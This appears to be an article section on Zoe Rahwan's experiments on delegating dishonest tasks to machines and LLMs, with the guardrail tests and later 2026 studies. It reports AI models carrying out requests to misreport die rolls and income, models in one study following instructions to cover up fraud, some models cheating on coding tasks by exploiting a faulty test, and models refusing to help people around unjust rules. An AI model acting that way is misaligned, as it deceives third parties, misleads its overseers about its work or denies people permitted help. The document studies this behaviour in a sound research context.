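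In these projects, Zoe Rahwan worked with people who studied how machines affect human behaviour, but her own experiments were still about people acting for themselves. In 2021, Nils Köbis, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan published "Bad machines corrupt good morals", a review in *Nature Human Behaviour* that cites the banker study by Zoe Rahwan and colleagues. All three later became her co-authors on the delegation experiments.

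Köbis, who trained as a psychologist in Münster and Amsterdam, was an expert on corruption. He wrote his 2018 doctoral thesis on its social psychology and spent four years at a centre for experimental economics at the University of Amsterdam. He then joined the Center for Humans and Machines in Berlin and is now a professor at the University of Duisburg-Essen. Bonnefon, a psychologist at the Toulouse School of Economics, had studied moral judgements about machines with Awad and Iyad Rahwan in the Moral Machine project.

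Iyad Rahwan, whom Zoe Rahwan names as her husband in her thesis, had built his research on large online experiments about people and machines, first at MIT and then in Berlin. She brought the honesty tasks and years of experience using them. The four co-authored the 2025 paper in *Nature*.

In her interview with the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Rahwan says the delegation work began in 2022 and that the team did not foresee how soon people would routinely hand tasks to AI. She doesn't explain in the interview why she took up the subject.

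## Delegating tasks to AI: the experiments and her conclusions

Economists call a person who delegates a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. A principal who wants to cheat needs an agent who will go along with it. Köbis and colleagues argue that "machine delegation", in which the agent is software, can make cheating easier. The principal can hint at a lie instead of spelling it out, and the machine lacks the moral discomfort that might make a human agent refuse. One of their real-life examples is a rent-pricing program that the US Justice Department alleged was used for price fixing. It had been marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price".

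Rahwan and Köbis are joint first authors of the paper. According to its list of contributions, Rahwan helped conceive the project, design the methods, analyse the data and write the text. The team registered its predictions in advance and recruited participants online, mostly in samples that matched the US population by age, gender and ethnicity.

### Rules, training data and a dial

In the first study, 597 people watched the same ten die rolls on a screen. The rolls added up to 35, and each point reported paid one US cent, so an honest report earned 35 cents and ten sixes earned 60. Some people reported the rolls themselves, while the others had to instruct a machine to do it in one of three ways:

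- They wrote rules, stating which number the machine should report for each side of the die.
- They trained the machine by choosing one of three sets of example reports: an honest set, a set with some inflated numbers, or a set of nothing but sixes.
- They gave the machine a goal by setting a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

The machines were simple programs. The one behind the dial had a target total for each setting and changed rolls at random until it reached the target.

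Of the people who reported for themselves, 95% were honest. Honesty fell to about 75% among those who wrote rules, 50% among those who chose training data and 15% among those who set the dial. In a second study of 801 people, those offered a machine could decide whether to use it. About half delegated, whichever method they were offered, although the team had expected the training data and the dial to attract more people than the rules. Those who delegated were about as dishonest as the people in the first study, who had no choice.

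The team also didn't expect the result for written rules. They had thought that telling a machine to report a six for every roll would feel about as bad as lying in person, because the person has to state the lie plainly. The drop in honesty from 95% to 75% suggests that a machine makes cheating easier even when the instructions are explicit. Writing one set of rules may also take less resolve than telling several lies in a row.

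The drop was large partly because people were unusually honest to begin with, which the on-screen die probably encouraged. The 15% also needs careful interpretation, because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have picked it 14% of the time. But the participants did not choose at random. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial chose the maximum, compared with one in six by chance.

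It is less clear how many of them thought of this as cheating. Neele Engelmann of the Center for Humans and Machines led a follow-up, *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* (2025), with Iyad Rahwan and Raluca Rilla, another author of the *Nature* paper, among her co-authors. Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues point out that rules, training data and a dial differ in too many ways to show why people cheat more with one than another, so they gave all 788 participants a dial and varied two things about it. Half could see a table of what the machine would report at each setting. Half had a dial that ran from "maximize honesty" to "maximize cheating" instead of from accuracy to profit.

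The table made no significant difference to cheating, although people used it. They tried more than seven settings on average, compared with fewer than three without it, and predicted the machine's reports more accurately. Changing the labels had a much larger effect. With the original labels, 31% chose the most profitable setting and 11% the accurate one. With the new labels, 20% chose the most profitable setting and 30% the honest one.

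These results fit the idea that people cheat more readily when nothing forces them to call it cheating, and are evidence against the idea that they cheat through machines because they do not know what the machine will do. But participants also rated the high settings as more acceptable under the original labels, and some may have thought the point of a paid game was to maximize profit. If so, the 85% who cheated with the dial in the *Nature* study include people who did not think they were doing anything wrong.

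Agne Kajackaite, a behavioural economist at the University of Milan, co-wrote the 2018 model of lying costs but took no part in this paper. In Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI*, she calls the research "well executed" and praises its statistical power. She was particularly interested in the finding that people cheat more when they can avoid blatantly asking for a lie. Lying damages people's self-image, she says, and the damage may be smaller when they merely nudge someone else to lie, especially a machine.

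### Written instructions

Most people who use AI write down what they want instead of setting a dial, so the later studies used large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text and able to follow instructions in ordinary language. This also allowed a direct comparison with human agents, because the person delegating can write the same message to either.

In the die-roll version, 390 principals each wrote one instruction for a person and one for a chatbot, and later said what they had wanted each agent to report. By their own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating. Independent readers put the figure at 40%, mainly because they saw more requests to cheat a little. Some messages were ambiguous. One principal told the agent to do the right thing but added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

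The tax game followed the study of honesty oaths, with the 35% tax again going to the Red Cross. The team recruited 993 principals and kept 695, after excluding 257 for nonsensical instructions, mostly because they had misunderstood the task, and 41 as likely bots. To catch bots, the researchers hid an instruction, in white text on a white background, to name hazelnut as a favourite ice cream.

The experiments did not clearly show that principals asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In the die-roll task, the difference was not significant (P = 0.12). In the tax game, principals wanted human agents to declare 85.0% of their income and machines 82.9%. This gap was statistically significant but small, and independent readers saw no difference between the two sets of instructions. Köbis and colleagues note that even two percentage points could matter a great deal to a tax authority.

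The experiments show that people cheat more through a machine than when they do the task themselves, but give little reason to think people prefer cheating through a machine to cheating through another person. The studies with rules, training data and a dial had no human agents, so people might cheat just as much if they could give a human assistant the goal of maximizing profit.

Ordinary language also lets people be as vague as they like, and the team had listed it among the methods that could make cheating easier. But principals who used it reported requesting cheating about as often as people who wrote rules, and far less often than people with a dial. People may find it more tempting to pick a ready-made option to maximize profit than to write the request in their own words.

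A supplementary experiment, in which principals chose an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports, provided somewhat stronger evidence of a preference for dishonest machines. Principals preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, but were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

### How often agents complied

The team gave the instructions to OpenAI's GPT-4 and to human agents (975 in the die-roll task and 869 in the tax game). The human agents did not know whether a message had been meant for a person or a machine. They could earn a bonus of up to 50 cents in the die-roll task and a dollar in the tax game by doing what the principal wanted, so refusing could cost them money.

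In the die-roll task, human agents fully carried out 42% of requests to cheat as much as possible, while GPT-4 fully carried out 93%. In the tax game, the figures were 26% and 61%. Even if people request no more cheating from machines than from humans, replacing human agents with machines like GPT-4 would lead to more cheating.

But GPT-4 was as likely as the human agents to be completely honest in such cases. Each declared the full income in 35 of every 100, according to figures on the tax game in the manuscript by Köbis and colleagues. The human agents declared part of the income in 39 cases, while GPT-4 did so in only four and otherwise declared everything or nothing.

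The tasks also left out much of real-life delegation. Nobody could gain more than 25 cents by cheating on the die rolls, and principals and agents could not collude or build a relationship. Experiments with a stronger social side have sometimes given more encouraging results. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), delegation made people more cooperative in a game about avoiding a shared loss. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), people were about as generous to a partner who had chosen to let an LLM decide as to one whose decisions an LLM had taken over at random. Neither experiment offered the same temptation to lie for money, so their results don't contradict those in *Nature*, but they do limit how far the *Nature* results extend to other kinds of delegation.

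### Guardrails

The team also tested whether a guardrail, a message added to a model's instructions to discourage or forbid cheating, would help. Without one, GPT-4, its successor GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of requests for full cheating in the die-roll task, and Meta's Llama 3.3 with 79%. (GPT-4's rate differs slightly from the 93% above because the team used only the messages meant for machines and ran each one several times.)

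The team used three messages. The first, which GPT-4 had condensed from AI companies' statements of their values, was a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity. The second identified misreporting in this task as dishonest, and the third flatly prohibited it. The team placed each message either in the system prompt, where developers put instructions that users don't see, or at the end of the principal's message, making six guardrails in all.

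The prohibition at the end of the principal's message worked best. In the die-roll task, it was the only guardrail that stopped the three newer models from cheating in most cases, while GPT-4 became mostly honest with any of the six. Köbis and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the newer models more strongly to please users, but they did not test this. In the tax game, the milder messages also worked fairly well when placed at the end, except with Llama. The team had expected specific wording to do better, partly because of the results on honesty oaths.

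The best guardrail is hard to use in practice. People who want a machine to cheat will not add a sentence forbidding it, and a general assistant would need a different prohibition for every task it might perform. This is easier for a company that sells a tool for a single job, such as preparing tax returns, because it could automatically add the sentence to each customer's message, as the experimenters did.

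### Newer models

The compliance rates are now mainly of historical interest. The team ran the die-roll guardrail tests in December 2024 and January 2025, and several generations of newer models have since overtaken all four models tested. Studies from 2026 suggest that a model's honesty depends heavily on the task, and that newer models differ widely.

*I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes a test in which 16 models had to protect a company's profits and received instructions to help cover up fraud and violence. Twelve followed the criminal instructions in at least half of the runs. One of the four that resisted was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had lied about die rolls almost every time someone asked. Models may refuse more readily when the wrongdoing is serious, or simply when it resembles cases from their safety training.

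In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), models worked on coding tasks that they could not complete honestly because one of the tests was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts and almost always reported the faulty test. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts and Gemini 3.6 Flash in all 120. The experiment measured whether models take shortcuts under pressure, which is different from whether they obey a person who asks for a lie.

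*The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) offers a closer parallel to the dial's "maximize profit" setting. It reports 3,600 trials in fictional companies and warns that system prompts about profit can make models more permissive. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) finds that models can recognise research misconduct when asked about it directly but still sometimes help with it. They refused more often when their system prompt encouraged them to consider the norms of responsible research before answering. Such a prompt covers a whole field, so it would be much easier to use than a separate prohibition for each task.

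But more refusals are not always an improvement. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that models also refuse to help people get around unjust or absurd rules. None of these studies repeats the die-roll task or the tax game, so they cannot show how often current models would comply with the requests Rahwan and her colleagues collected.

Other researchers have started to build on the findings. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, predicts that dishonest behaviour will increase as people delegate more, because developers design AI systems to please their users. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models how people's moral preferences might evolve when they can choose AI agents to act for them. It assumes that delegation leaves the psychological burden of behaving badly unchanged, whereas Rahwan and her co-authors think people cheat more mainly because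 delegation reduces that burden.

### Rahwan's conclusions

In the press release, Rahwan's main explanation is that AI creates "a convenient moral distance between people and their actions". In her joint interview with Köbis for the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, she compares it to sending a drone into a shop to "get me that item" instead of shoplifting in person. She also says in the press release that AI can lead people to request things they might not ask of other humans. Her evidence for this second claim is much weaker, since the difference was small in the tax game and not significant in the die-roll task.

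She thinks vague goals increase the distance because they let people deny, even to themselves, that they asked for anything wrong. In the interview, she contrasts telling someone exactly how to lie on a tax form with telling them to "minimize my tax burden" and ignoring how they do it. Engelmann's results support her emphasis on wording but also suggest that explaining to people what the machine will do is not enough to make them honest.

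The same vagueness makes it hard to hold anyone responsible afterwards. Rahwan says a log may record that a user told an AI system to maximize profit, but not whether the user meant this innocently or as a veiled request to cheat. She concludes that without a fundamental change in how developers design safeguards, "we are largely stuck in a reactive position". She was also unimpressed by the general reminder based on the AI companies' values, telling Scientific American that the companies' "own language was not able to deter unethical requests".

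Köbis answered the interview's questions about regulation and markets. He holds users, developers and the design of the systems responsible. He calls for stronger ethical defaults, logs of what people delegate, and limits on goal-only instructions in sensitive fields such as finance and health care. He also worries that the market rewards AI systems that help people cheat. Rahwan's point about intent shows a weakness in relying on logs, although they would still help when someone has asked for a lie outright. Limiting goal-only instructions would address the problem she describes more directly.

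Rahwan's own main recommendation is that people should always be able to do a task themselves. After trying all the options, 74% of the principals in both the die-roll study and the tax study said they would prefer to do similar tasks themselves in future. Even most of those who had cheated said this. Rahwan had expected people to delegate willingly, since they could profit without bearing the full moral burden, and she concludes from their reluctance that designers should not force people to delegate. In her 2025 report for the Max Planck Society, she adds that strengthening people's "moral autonomy" could help them use AI responsibly.

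The recommendation is sensible, but it may not reduce cheating much. In the second study, people who chose to delegate were no more honest than those who had to, so the option helps only if people who would otherwise cheat through a machine decide to do the task themselves. Reporting ten die rolls without help is also easy, and far fewer people may want to do a task themselves if it takes a whole weekend.
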